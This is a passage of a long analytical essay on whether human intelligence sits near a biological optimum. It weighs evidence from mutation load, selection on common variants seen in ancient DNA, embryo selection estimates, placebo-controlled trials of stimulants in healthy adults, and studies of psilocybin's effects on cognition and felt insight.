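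A trait can be highly heritable and still shift like this. Taller parents tend to have taller children, for example, yet average height rose as food improved. Modern twin studies include hardly anyone who left school at ten or went hungry, so the conditions that changed most over the century barely vary among their participants. According to Nautilus, the average American adult had about seven years of schooling in 1900, against more than thirteen now. If each extra year adds 1 to 5 IQ points, six extra years would add 6 to 30 points, so schooling could explain most of the rise or only a small part of it.

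In some countries the rise in scores has since stopped or reversed. In a 2018 study of more than 730,000 Norwegian conscripts, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found that scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell. The same pattern appeared when they compared brothers, so the decline was not simply due to less able parents having a larger share of the children. Something in the environment raised scores and then lowered them. So most people in 1900 scored far below what human biology already allowed on these tests, and perhaps many people still do.

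### Mutation load

None of this explains why genetic differences in intelligence exist. If intelligence helped our ancestors raise children, selection should have spread the best genetic variants to everyone. The puzzle received little attention for a while, partly because evolutionary psychologists and behaviour geneticists worked almost separately for over a decade, as Arslan and Penke recount.

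One answer is that selection never finishes the job, because new harmful mutations keep arriving. Their number settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as they appear, which geneticists call mutation-selection balance. The level is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose each person is born with an average of 0.5 new mutations that harm the brain, and each one lowers fitness by 0.1%. Then

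mutations carried = new mutations ÷ cost of each = 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500.

With 500 mutations per person, selection removes 500 × 0.001 = 0.5 of them in each generation, as many as arise. A typical mutation lasts 1,000 generations, or about 25,000 years. The number each person carries varies by chance, with an SD of about 22, the square root of 500.

Someone with 2 SD fewer harmful mutations than average, which is fewer than about 98% of people have, therefore still carries about 455 of them, or 91% of the average of 500. A person with none would be about 22 SD above the mean if the effects added up. On these numbers, nobody has ever come close to that.

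The result depends heavily on how harmful each mutation is, which nobody knows well.

| Fitness cost of each mutation | Mutations carried | SD of the number carried | Distance from the average to a mutation-free genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 22 | 22 SD |
| 1% | 50 | 7 | 7 SD |
| 10% | 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 SD |

In the last row, about one person in 150 carries no harmful mutations. The most intelligent people would then already be roughly at the limit of the human design, and correcting everyone else's genes would only bring them up to that level. In the first row, the design could allow far greater intelligence than any human has ever had.

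These are SDs of the mutation load, and they equal SDs of intelligence only if the load causes all the differences in intelligence, which it certainly doesn't. Sequencing gives a rough idea of how much it might cause. Each letter of DNA mutates about once in 100 million copies, so a variant that reduces fitness by 0.1% should typically have a frequency of about 1 in 100,000. The main analysis by Wainschtein and colleagues excluded variants rarer than 1 in 10,000, so the effect of the load in the first row would mostly lie in the gap between the 33% heritability they found from sequencing and the 41% they found from relatives.

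If mutation load accounted for the whole gap of 8 percentage points, it would have an SD of about 0.28 on the scale of intelligence, or 4 IQ points. A mutation-free genome would then be about 6 SD above the mean (22 × 0.28), which by rank is roughly where the top two or three people alive would be. This estimate is very loose, because the gap might be zero or twice as large, and somewhat more common variants can also be harmful. It suggests that repairing every mutation might raise an average person's intelligence a great deal, but not by the 22 SD of the simple example.

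Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, are more sceptical about mutation load. They argue that mutations clearly cause many cases of very low intelligence, but that differences within the normal range seem surprisingly little affected by them. They suggest that evolution may have canalised brain development, meaning that development reaches much the same result despite small disruptions. In that case most mutations would have little effect on intelligence, so removing them would do little to raise it.

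Fathers' ages provide only a weak test of whether mutation load causes differences in intelligence if the mutations are mild. Older fathers pass on more new mutations, but a father who is ten years older adds only about 15 to a total of around 70. In the example, about 0.1 of those extra mutations would harm the brain. Even if load caused every difference in intelligence, so that each harmful mutation lowered IQ by about two-thirds of a point, the child would lose less than a tenth of a point. A study that found no effect would be evidence against highly damaging new mutations, but not against an effect from the 500 old ones.

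Mutation-selection balance would produce variation in intelligence whether the brain's design was impossible to improve or had room for enormous improvement. AI Impacts points out that this variation depends only on the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm that an average mutation does.

### Stabilising selection, balancing selection and lag

Perhaps more intelligence did not always mean more children. Under stabilising selection, people near the middle of a trait's range have the highest fitness, as with birth weight, where very small and very large babies both do worse. This kind of selection removes variation extremely slowly when each variant has a small effect. If the average is already at the optimum, a variant that slightly increases the trait is as likely to help its carrier as to harm them, so selection barely changes how common it is.

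*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a variant that shifts a trait by about a hundredth of an SD. If the best value of the trait changes, selection can move the population towards it in about 100 generations. Once the population is there, clearing out the leftover variants takes 10,000 to 100,000 generations. Even 10,000 generations is about 250,000 years, almost as long as our species has existed. This slow clearing fits the thousands of common variants of tiny effect rather better than mutation load does.

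If stabilising selection is the main explanation, the average human brain is close to an optimum for fitness, and people who score high on intelligence tests are past it. Because fitness changes little near its peak, the brain's design could still have room for more intelligence.

Balancing selection keeps two or more variants of a gene in a population because none of them is best for everyone. The main variant that causes cystic fibrosis may be an example. Two copies cause severe disease, but a single copy might protect against some infection. Akbari and colleagues found no steady rise or fall in how common this variant is, and suggest that balancing selection has maintained it. Penke and Jokela think that personality follows this pattern, since a bold person may do well in one setting and a cautious person in another. If general intelligence follows it too, there is no single best human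 design to be near, but this is harder to argue because it isn't obvious where people with a low g would have had the advantage.

The remaining explanation is that the best value of a trait keeps changing and genetic change lags behind it. Variants that help under the new conditions would be getting more common but would not yet be universal. Of the four explanations, this one most directly implies that the design the average person inherits is below its present optimum. It is also the one researchers can check, using DNA from old bones.

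### What ancient DNA adds

Akbari and colleagues assembled DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict how common the variant was, after accounting for how closely those people were related to one another. Migration can also change how common a variant is, but a steady trend across many times and places suggests selection. They found 479 places in the genome where selection was more than 99% likely, compared with 21 in the best earlier study. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks interprets the result as an acceleration of human evolution and as support for a model he and others proposed almost twenty years earlier.

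The team also added up thousands of variants that predict a trait today and tested whether the total had changed over time. The total for intelligence test scores rose by 0.74 SD over 10,000 years, with a standard error of 0.12. The totals for years of schooling and household income also rose. Nearly all of these increases happened before about 2,000 years ago. Variants linked to brain volume showed no trend.

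A rise of 0.74 SD in a genetic score predicts a much smaller rise in intelligence. If the score predicts 5% of the differences in test results, as Savage's did, the predicted gain is about 2.5 IQ points. The true change could have been several times larger, because the score misses most of the relevant variants. It could also have been close to nothing, because the variants' effects were estimated in people in modern industrial societies, and nobody knows what they did for an early farmer. For most of the period, hardly anyone could read and nobody took tests. It is not yet clear what made each gene useful in prehistory (Dutchen, 2026, *Massive Ancient-DNA Study Reveals Natural Selection Has Accelerated in Recent Human Evolution*). The variants that raise predicted test scores also overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on metabolism.

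Geneticists have good reason to be wary of such findings. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings* describes how researchers believed for years that they had found recent selection on height. In 2019 they learned that all or nearly all of the signal came from population stratification, meaning differences in ancestry that happened to correlate with differences in height. Akbari and colleagues found the same false signal for height, strong enough that it would normally be considered conclusive, and it disappeared when they applied their correction. They also repeated the test for schooling using genetic effects that other researchers had measured in East Asia, where the same ancestry-related errors should not appear, and the trend remained. Effects from family studies showed the same trend more weakly. The selection therefore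 looks real, even if its target is unknown.

So human brains were probably not at a fixed optimum 10,000 years ago, and there was enough ordinary genetic variation for selection to change them. The lack of change since then might mean that they reached a new optimum, or that the advantage of higher intelligence went away. In Iceland over the past century, selection has worked against the genetic variants that predict more schooling. Selection can evidently favor higher test scores in one era and lower scores in another.

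### Adding up every good variant

Hsu calculated how intelligent a person would be with the better version of every common variant that affects intelligence. Suppose there are 10,000 such variants, each with a better and a worse version. If inheriting them were like tossing 10,000 coins, people would have 5,000 better versions on average, with an SD of 50, and a person with all 10,000 would be 100 SD above the average. In Nautilus, Hsu converts this to an IQ of more than 1,000, but grants that the scale may mean nothing at that level. IQ scores that high are in fact meaningless, because even the top-ranked person among the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived would have an IQ of about 200.

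The variants also differ from fair coins. An abstract by Hsu, quoted in Thompson (2014), describes them as moderately rare and mostly harmful. If the bad version of each had a frequency of 5%, the average person would have only 500 of them, with an SD of about 22, and removing them all would bring a gain of about 23 SD instead of 100. That is almost the same gain as in the mutation example, because in both cases most people already have the good version of most variants, so less remains to be gained.

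Hsu's case rests on the finding that genetic effects mostly add up. Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, notes that the largest part of the genetic variation in both height and intelligence is of this simple additive kind. But nearly all the people in those studies are within 3 SD of the average, and a curve can look straight over a short stretch. Let x be the number of SDs by which someone's variants exceed the average, and suppose that the actual gain in ability is

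gain = x − 0.01x².

At x = 2 the gain is 1.96, too close to 2 for any existing study to detect the difference. The gain peaks at 25 SD when x is 50 and falls back to zero at x = 100, so this slight curvature would eliminate all of Hsu's 100 SD. At x = 22, which corresponds to removing 500 mutations, the gain is still about 17 SD, only about a fifth less than it would be without the curvature.

Removing mutations is also likely to be safer than combining the best common variants, because the normal version of each damaged gene already works in nearly everybody, alongside the normal versions of nearly all the others. No one has ever had the ideal set of common variants, and some of them presumably help by pushing the same process in the same direction. Slightly more growth of some type of cell might be good, but a thousand times that increase could cause a tumour.

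Height illustrates the problem. Slate Star Codex compares the claim to a food supplement that makes people five light years tall. That comparison is exaggerated, but an SD of height is about 7 centimetres, so 100 SDs would still add 7 metres and produce a man nearly 9 metres tall, whose bones could not support him. *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) objects more bluntly to the idea that scientists could find every gene involved and turn each one up to its maximum.

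Hsu's best evidence is from farming. Breeders have moved some populations by as much as 30 SD, and broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. So genetic effects can add up far beyond a population's original range. But the breeders worked over many generations and could discard the failures at each step, and many of the resulting birds have weak legs and hearts. If even a tenth of Hsu's 100 SD were available, the typical human genome would be far below the best that existing human variants could produce. Studying natural variation can't settle whether that much is available, because there is nobody with such a genome to test.

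Predicted gains within the observed range are much smaller. Hsu thought that parents who chose the best of about ten embryos could add 15 or more points to a child's IQ. Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, calculates an upper limit of about 9 points by assuming that common variants explain a third of the variation in scores. Only half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings, which gives an SD of about 6 points, and the best of ten embryos is on average about 1.5 SDs above the mean. Within families, common variants explain less than half as much as Gwern assumed, so the real limit is probably nearer 6 points.

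## What stimulants do to healthy people's thinking

Stimulants temporarily change the chemistry of a healthy brain, so researchers can use them to test whether its usual state is already the best for thinking. They have compared stimulants with a placebo in well over a thousand healthy volunteers.

Brain cells signal by releasing chemicals, then take many of these back through proteins called transporters. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) blocks the transporters for dopamine, which affects motivation, and more weakly those for norepinephrine, which affects alertness. Both chemicals therefore act for longer. Amphetamine (Adderall) does the same and also makes cells release more dopamine. Modafinil, prescribed for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, weakly blocks the dopamine transporter and changes the levels of several other chemicals. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, which builds up during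 the day and makes people sleepy. Nicotine stimulates some of the receptors for acetylcholine, which affects attention and learning.

Algernon's law should apply best to these systems, because the brain already adjusts all of them. A mutation could do much the same as methylphenidate by making the dopamine transporter slightly less effective, and many people already have a variant of the COMT gene that slows the breakdown of dopamine. If more dopamine simply made people think better, without drawbacks, selection could easily have increased it. A drug that improved every kind of thinking would therefore be a surprise, and good evidence that the healthy brain is not at a local optimum for thinking.

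### Average gains in healthy adults

*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of single doses in adults who were not short of sleep. It measured each effect as the average score on the drug minus the average on placebo, divided by the SD of the scores. An effect of 0.20 therefore corresponds to 3 points on a scale with an SD of 15, like IQ, although most of these tests measure one narrow skill.

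| Drug | Average effect, in SDs | 95% confidence interval | Points on an IQ-type scale | Skills with a clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modafinil | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 | 1.8 | Updating what one holds in mind (0.28) |
| Methylphenidate | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 3.2 | Recall (0.43), sustained attention (0.42), holding back a response (0.27) |
| Amphetamine | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 | 3.2 | None |

Roberts and colleagues conclude that amphetamine produces no improvement. That seems too strong, because amphetamine's average effect is the same as methylphenidate's, though less certain. All three averages may also be too high, because another 22 papers, many of which reported no effect, lacked the figures needed for the analysis.

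Other reviews found similar results. Irena Ilieva and colleagues pooled trials of amphetamine and methylphenidate in 2015. They found an effect of 0.45 on memory tested after a delay, about 0.20 on immediate memory and on holding back a response, and no clear effect on working memory. Battleday and Brem reviewed the modafinil trials in *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015). According to Roberts and colleagues, they thought the drug probably improves planning and similar skills, especially on complex tasks, but found the evidence on attention and learning less convincing.

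An earlier trial came closer to measuring general ability. *Objective and Subjective Cognitive Enhancing Effects of Mixed Amphetamine Salts* (Ilieva, Boland and Farah, 2013) tested 46 young adults on 20 mg of Adderall and on a placebo, on different days. The 13 measures included Raven's matrices, a test of reasoning about abstract patterns, and questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The group as a whole did not improve on any of them. Participants still believed the drug had helped them more than the placebo, so students' enthusiasm for Adderall is poor evidence that it works. The trial could easily have missed a gain of 3 points on an IQ-type scale, though, because the researchers designed it to detect an effect of 0.5 SD, or 7.5 points.

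### Knapsacks and chess

Most laboratory tests are much simpler than the problems for which people take these drugs. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, used a harder task, in which people try to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. For example, if the limit is 10 kilograms, item A might weigh 6 kilograms and be worth 12, while B and C might each weigh 5 kilograms and be worth 9. Someone who starts with the best value per kilogram takes A and has no room for anything else, but B and C together are worth 18. The problems in the study had 10 or 12 items, and 12 items allow 4,096 combinations.

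Forty adults each took methylphenidate, amphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, in random order and at least a week apart. They spent about 29 seconds longer on each knapsack problem on methylphenidate, and about 19 seconds longer on amphetamine. They also moved six or seven more items in or out of the knapsack. Despite the extra effort, they found the best solution about half the time with or without a drug, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly on the drugs.

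Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs lowered the quality of effort, because each move added less value. Part of this drop is arithmetic. Someone who reaches 95% of the best value in 20 moves gains an average of 4.75 percentage points a move. If they spend six more moves trying alternatives and then return to the same solution, the average falls to 3.65, even though they made no mistake. Better evidence is that the first full knapsack tried by people on the drugs had fewer items in common with the best one. They seem to have started less systematically, and the extra time didn't make up for it.

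Andreas Franke, Klaus Lieb and colleagues tested chess players in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess* (2017). On each of four days, 39 men took one of the three drugs or a placebo and played twenty 15-minute games against a computer program set to their strength. They played more slowly on the drugs and ran out of time more often. Over all 3,059 games, the drugs made no difference to their results.

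The researchers found a benefit from modafinil and methylphenidate only when they adjusted for game length or left out the 183 chess games lost on time. ECNP's *Cognitive enhancing drugs can improve chess play* (2017), a press release from a European scientific society, compares the gain to always having the white pieces, which improves the chance of winning by around 5%.

But leaving out games lost on time removes only losses, and it removes more of them from the drug days. Suppose a player wins 50 games out of 100 on both placebo and a drug, but loses 2 on time with the placebo and 8 with the drug. Without those games, the player has won 50 out of 98 on placebo, or 51%, and 50 out of 92 on the drug, or 54%. The drug appears to add 3 percentage points even though the player has won no more games. I invented the numbers of losses on time, but they are in line with the 6% of games that players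 actually lost this way. Leaving out these games may not explain the whole gain, since caffeine also caused more losses on time without a statistically significant benefit.

Even if the gain is real, it comes from thinking longer. Chess Daily News' *Even Chess Leagues Have to Deal With Performance-Enhancing Drugs* quotes the researchers as writing that the drugs "do not enhance the quality of thinking and decision-making per time unit". The drugs make players more able or willing to spend time on a move. That may help in a slow tournament game, but the knapsack trial shows that thinking longer doesn't always help, because hardly anyone there ran out of time.

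### Do weak performers gain and strong performers lose?

If performance follows an inverted-U curve as dopamine rises, stimulants could help people who start with too little dopamine and impair people who already have enough, leaving an average effect near zero. *When we enhance cognition with Adderall, do we sacrifice creativity?* (Farah, 2008) reports such a pattern on one of four creativity tests given to 16 young adults. Adderall improved the scores of people who usually did badly on that test and lowered the scores of those who usually did well.

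Studies like this can produce the same pattern even when the drug does nothing. Every test score depends partly on luck, such as a good night's sleep or a correct guess. People with the highest scores on one day have usually had good luck as well as high ability, and on another day their luck will on average be ordinary. Their scores therefore tend to fall, while the lowest scores tend to rise. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

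Suppose a drug has no effect, people's scores on the placebo and drug days correlate at 0.7, and a researcher splits people into halves by their placebo scores. The top half will average 0.80 SD above the mean on the placebo day but only 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56 SD above it on the drug day. The drug will therefore seem to lower the top half's scores by 0.24 SD and raise the bottom half's by the same amount. This false effect is slightly larger than the average benefit of methylphenidate in the table.

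The solution is to sort people by something other than their placebo score. Ilieva and colleagues tested everyone in separate sessions before the trial. Anyone who had been lucky in those sessions would score lower on both the drug and placebo by the same amount, so the difference between the two would be unaffected. The drug helped weaker performers more than stronger ones on only 2 of the 13 measures, recalling words and finding shapes hidden in a larger figure, with weak evidence of the same pattern on Raven's matrices. If the measures were independent, chance alone would produce at least two such results about 14% of the time. The hidden-figures result is more convincing than the word-recall result because Farah's earlier study also found it.

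Researchers can also sort people by a different test, such as IQ. *Cognitive effects of modafinil in student volunteers may depend on IQ* (Randall, Shneerson and File, 2005) combined two earlier studies with 89 students in total. Modafinil helped students with an average IQ of 106 to detect targets in a long, dull task, but did not help those with an average of 115.5. The higher-IQ group did not get worse, and may have had little room to improve because the test was easy. Even the lower-IQ group was above the population average, so the study did not compare people of low and high intelligence.

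Biological measures also avoid the problem. Ilieva and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which people whose COMT variant leaves them with more dopamine gained less from amphetamine and got worse on some tasks. According to PsyPost (2023), Sayali and colleagues used brain scans in a separate session to measure how much dopamine people make, and found that methylphenidate could raise or lower creativity depending on their brain chemistry.

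Bowman and colleagues found the most dramatic version of this pattern. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to fall below average on each drug, and the differences between people shrank. Regression to the mean alone wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would leave the spread between people unchanged and keep the placebo leaders slightly ahead. The paper instead rules it out because the order of the drugs was random, but people with lucky placebo scores would tend to score closer to average in other sessions whatever the order. Oddly, people who did relatively well on amphetamine tended to do relatively badly on methylphenidate, although both drugs raise dopamine. A single inverted-U curve can't easily explain that.

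People who start from a lower level plausibly gain more from stimulants. There is less evidence that strong performers get worse, and most of it comes from a few tasks and small groups.

### Wakefulness, motivation and ability

People can score higher because they are more awake, try harder or work faster, as well as because they can solve harder problems. Brain scans can partly distinguish these causes. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) compared resting brain scans from 5,795 American children aged 8 to 11, of whom 337 had taken a stimulant that morning. The study measured how closely activity in different parts of the brain rose and fell together.

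The largest differences were in regions that control movement and reflect how awake a person is, followed by regions that respond to expected rewards. The networks that direct attention showed no significant difference, although the sample was large enough to give a 95% chance of detecting one. The overall pattern resembled the pattern in children who slept longer, with a correlation of 0.58. In a separate experiment, five healthy adults who took methylphenidate showed the same main changes.

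The children's results fit this too. Stimulants were associated with better test scores in children with ADHD, and with better school grades in children who slept too little. Well-rested children without ADHD who took a stimulant did no better than those who didn't, except that they reacted about a tenth of a second faster. But the study did not assign the drugs at random. Only 18% of the children taking them met the study's strict definition of ADHD, while 75% met a looser one. Many of the children who took stimulants and were counted as not having ADHD may therefore have had milder problems. The drug could have raised their scores to the normal level, and comparing them with children who didn't take it would not have shown the improvement.

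*Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* points the other way.

In the methamphetamine experiment, the drug strengthened both a network linked to sustained attention and one linked to arousal. The two networks share many connections, so part of the disagreement may be about which connections count as "attention".

Some evidence suggests that modafinil helps healthy people with harder problems. In *Effects of modafinil on non-verbal cognition, task enjoyment and creative thinking*, healthy volunteers did better on the drug at the most difficult levels of tests of planning, decision making and spatial memory. They also enjoyed the tests more, so they may only have tried harder when the problems became unpleasant. A trial could check this by offering people on placebo a large reward for good scores. If they then did as well as people on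 modafinil, that would suggest the drug had increased motivation rather than ability.

*Doping in chess*, a German review, notes that all the effects of stimulants are stronger in tired people and attributes the memory gains mostly to better concentration.

### Why would the brain have a switch set to "think worse"?

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander asks in Slate Star Codex's *Cognitive Enhancers* why smart drugs should exist at all. If a drug works by flipping a switch in the brain, as people often say, why would the brain ever leave that switch in the position that makes thinking worse? The essay is mainly about acetylcholine, which several supposed smart drugs affect, including nicotine. The psychologist Jennifer Rusted considers nicotine the most reliable cognitive enhancer available.

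Alexander's most developed answer, which he calls very speculative, is that acetylcholine helps to set how much the brain learns from each new observation. A simple model shows why no single setting would always be best. Let

new estimate = old estimate + a × (observation − old estimate),

where a is the learning rate. Suppose that each observation is typically wrong by 10 units. In a stable world, a learner with a = 0.1 averages out most of the noise and ends up with a typical error of about 2.3 units, while one with a = 0.5 has an error of about 5.8. But if the true value suddenly changes, the slow learner still has 59% of the gap to close after five observations, and the fast learner only 3%. A brain that sometimes faces each situation needs to be able to turn the rate up and down.

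In one experiment that Alexander describes, people who took galantamine, an Alzheimer's drug that raises acetylcholine, adapted slightly faster when the meaning of a cue changed. The data were noisy, and another study found that a drug that blocks some acetylcholine receptors didn't change learning rate. If the idea is right, a student on nicotine might memorise dates better but attach too much importance to each one.

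Alexander also suggests that there may be no drawback today, which would make this another case of an altered trade-off. Much of what our ancestors saw and heard was unreliable, but a good textbook is almost always right, so it could make sense to learn more from each of its sentences than the brain does by default.

The evidence on amphetamine and methylphenidate better fits a different answer, that the switch mainly controls whether people carry on with a task. Kay and colleagues suggest that stimulants make dull work seem more rewarding, so people are less inclined to look for something else to do. The switch's other position would then lead people to look for something better to do, rather than make them think worse. Similarly, wakefulness has to be turned down at times so that the brain can sleep.

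### What small gains say about an optimum

The gains in recall and sustained attention suggest that healthy people usually perform slightly below their best on those tasks in a laboratory. Since a small change can improve performance, the brain is not at a local optimum for them. But limiting effort may be sensible when the task is watching a screen for rare targets, and volunteers have little reason to try harder.

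*Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot trial in men, tested whether the gains in recall and attention came with losses in other abilities, and found no such losses. Methylphenidate improved memory a day after learning, caffeine improved sustained attention, and modafinil had no measurable effect. But the trial was small and could easily have missed a small loss. Nearly all research in this area also tests single doses, so it can't detect the effects of months of poor sleep.

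The reasoning results are compatible with healthy people being at a peak, on a gentle slope, or spread across both sides of a peak. If each person takes both the drug and a placebo, and scores on different days correlate at 0.7, a trial needs about 120 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 3 IQ-type points. Detecting a gain of 1 point with the same probability takes about 1,060 people, far more than any trial described here included.

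Even a precise estimate of zero effect on reasoning would suggest only that the levels of a few chemicals are about right for reasoning, given the rest of the brain as it is. Stimulants don't add neurons or rewire existing ones, so they can't show how much better a brain with those changes would think.

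## What psychedelics do to thinking

Stimulants adjust chemicals that the brain already raises and lowers over an ordinary day. Psychedelics such as LSD and psilocybin, the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms, change thinking far more drastically. According to an influential account, they weaken expectations that a person holds too firmly, much as shaking a tray can free a marble from a shallow dent and let it roll into a deeper one. If healthy people's thinking also gets stuck in this way, a single dose might improve it for a long time.

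### Relaxed beliefs and a flatter landscape

*REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (Carhart-Harris and Friston, 2019) bases its account of psychedelics on the theory that the brain constantly predicts what its senses are about to report. REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". In this theory, higher levels of the brain hold general expectations, called priors, and send predictions down to lower levels, which send back the prediction errors. How much an error changes a prior depends on the precision of each, which is roughly the brain's confidence in it. Psychedelics stimulate the serotonin 2A receptor, which is especially common in high-level regions. The paper proposes that this lowers the precision of high-level priors, so that errors can change them more easily.

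Lower confidence only helps someone who was overconfident. Suppose the truth typically differs from a person's expectation by 10 units, and their observation is typically off by 10 units too. The best estimate is halfway between the expectation and the observation, with a typical error of 7.1 units. A rigid person who gives the expectation nine times as much weight as the observation has a typical error of 9.1. If a drug cuts the weight of everyone's expectations, relative to observations, to a third, the rigid person's error falls to 7.9, but the well-calibrated person's error rises to 7.9. So REBUS gives a reason to expect benefits in depression, where Carhart-Harris and Friston think gloomy beliefs carry too much weight, but no general reason to expect them in healthy people.

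Carhart-Harris and Friston also describe the brain as moving over a landscape, where each valley is a state it tends to settle into. (Low ground is good here, so a valley corresponds to a peak in the earlier examples.) The drug makes the valleys shallower for a few hours, and as it wears off they deepen again, perhaps in new places. They compare this to simulated annealing, a computing method for escaping a local optimum.

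The earlier walker is stuck on the second of seven spots with heights of 2, 5, 3, 1, 4, 9 and 6. Annealing allows a downward step of size d with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that starts high and gradually falls. To reach the highest spot, the walker must take two downward steps of 2 each. At T = 0.5 it would accept both about once in 3,000 tries, but at T = 5 the chance is 45%. A high temperature can also move a walker off the highest spot, since at T = 5 it would accept the two steps down towards the lower peak 20% of the time. A computer can lower the temperature slowly, repeat the search and keep the best result, but a psychedelic wears off in about six hours and the person might settle somewhere worse.

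This landscape describes the states of a single brain, so leaving a valley changes something the person has learned, such as a habit or a view of themselves, but not the brain's inherited design. Depth in the landscape represents how well a person's beliefs predict their experience, not how intelligent they are, so someone could reach a deeper valley and be happier there without getting better at algebra.

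REBUS predicts that brain activity will become more varied and less predictable on the drug, and that beliefs may change permanently afterwards. It is one of three prominent models of how psychedelics work, according to *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*. Carhart-Harris and Friston use it to explain insight, paranoia, suggestibility and much else, which makes it hard to refute. Some beliefs also seem to strengthen rather than relax. *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* reports that people moved away from the view that everything is physical, but some became more confident that mind is present throughout nature.

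### Thinking during the drug's effects

The prediction about brain activity has held up well. In *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain*, Siegel, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) scanned seven healthy adults about 18 times each, before, during and after a high dose (25 mg) of psilocybin and a dose of methylphenidate. They measured how closely activity in different brain regions rose and fell together. In the six people they could analyse, this pattern changed about 3.5 times as much on psilocybin as it normally does from one day to the next, compared with 1.1 times as much on methylphenidate. The change on psilocybin was as large as the usual difference in this pattern between two people.

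The participants' brain networks had mostly returned to normal by later scans. But the connection between the front of the hippocampus (a region important for memory) and a network involved in thinking about oneself stayed slightly weaker for about three weeks. The study did not test whether anyone's thinking had improved.

People generally think worse while a psychedelic is active. *Acute effects of psilocybin on attention and executive functioning in healthy volunteers* (Yousefi, Lietz et al., 2025) combined 42 results from 13 studies of attention, working memory and executive functions, such as switching between rules or holding back a response. People on psilocybin were slower by 1.13 SDs, so a typical person on the drug was slower than about 87% of people without it. The best estimate for accuracy is a drop of 0.45 SDs, with a confidence interval that only just includes zero, so the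 paper's conclusion that accuracy did not change is too generous.

*Cognitive functioning associated with acute and subacute effects of classic psychedelics* (Basedow, Majić and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a wider range of drugs, with similar results. Of 23 studies of attention on a full dose, 15 found impairment on at least one test and none found an improvement. Executive function got worse on at least one test in 16 of 24 studies and better in five. Basedow and colleagues rated every placebo-controlled trial as having a high risk of bias, mainly because people can tell when they have taken a psychedelic. That is a serious problem for mood questionnaires, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large loss of speed.

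Rats may respond differently from humans. *Acute psilocybin enhances cognitive flexibility in rats* reports that healthy rats became more flexible while the drug was active, whereas the human results suggest the opposite. Flexibility is also only one cognitive skill.

Creativity is the ability people most often credit psychedelics with improving. In *Spontaneous and deliberate creative cognition during and after psilocybin exposure*, Mason, Kuypers and colleagues (2021) gave 60 healthy people either a placebo or a moderate dose of psilocybin (about 12 mg for a 70 kg person). In one test, participants had 30 seconds to find the one correct link between pictures in different rows, which requires convergent thinking. They then listed as many other links as they could. People on psilocybin scored 0.85 SDs lower on finding the correct link and listed fewer alternatives. Yet they rated their own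 insightfulness 1.78 SDs higher than the placebo group rated theirs, agreeing more with statements such as "I had very original thoughts".

### Feeling an insight and having one

Mason and colleagues offer two explanations for this mismatch. The drug may make ordinary ideas feel brilliant, or it may help with spontaneous ideas that a timed test can't measure. To decide between them, researchers would need to check whether the ideas that felt like insights were any good.

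Without drugs, the feeling of insight is usually a helpful sign that an answer is correct. *The Aha! Glow* (2026) reviews experiments with anagrams, magic tricks and other puzzles that have a known answer, in which solutions that came with an "Aha!" were more often correct than those people worked out step by step. But experimenters can also induce the feeling for wrong answers. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, 150 people tried to solve anagrams, some of which followed words chosen to suggest a particular wrong answer. People gave a wrong answer with an "Aha!" on 35–39% of those anagrams, compared with 6–9% of the others.

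Nobody seems to have run this kind of experiment with a psychedelic. The drug may well make insights more common but less reliable. Suppose 10% of someone's ideas are right, and the person normally gets an "Aha!" from 80% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then about 47% of the ideas that feel like insights are correct. If a drug raised those rates to 95% of the right ideas and 40% of the wrong ones, the person would have more than twice as many "Aha!" moments, but only 21% of them would be correct.

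Many insights that people report after psychedelics can't be checked against a known answer. *Towards psychedelic apprenticeship* gives the example of a woman with a scar on her hand who comes to feel, during a session, that her late mother burned her with a cigarette when she was a baby. Even if the feeling is overwhelming, she can't tell from it whether this happened. Trials often use the Psychological Insight Scale, which records only whether people think they have gained insight. *Validation of the Psychological Insight Scale* suggests that future research should check whether some people are mistaking lasting delusions for insights.

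### The weeks after a full dose

The annealing picture concerns what happens after the drug has worn off. Mason and colleagues tested their volunteers again after seven days. The psilocybin group now listed more new uses for household objects than the placebo group, a difference of 0.52 SDs that was barely statistically significant. The participants themselves reported which of their ideas were new to them, although Mason and colleagues call the improvement objective. Independent raters found the psilocybin group's ideas no more original.

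The same group was still 0.60 SDs behind the placebo group at finding the correct link between pictures. Both groups had improved since their first attempt, but the placebo group improved more. This suggests that people get better at the test with practice, and that psilocybin reduced this benefit. Earlier studies without a placebo group found better convergent thinking after a psychedelic, but that improvement may have come only from practice.

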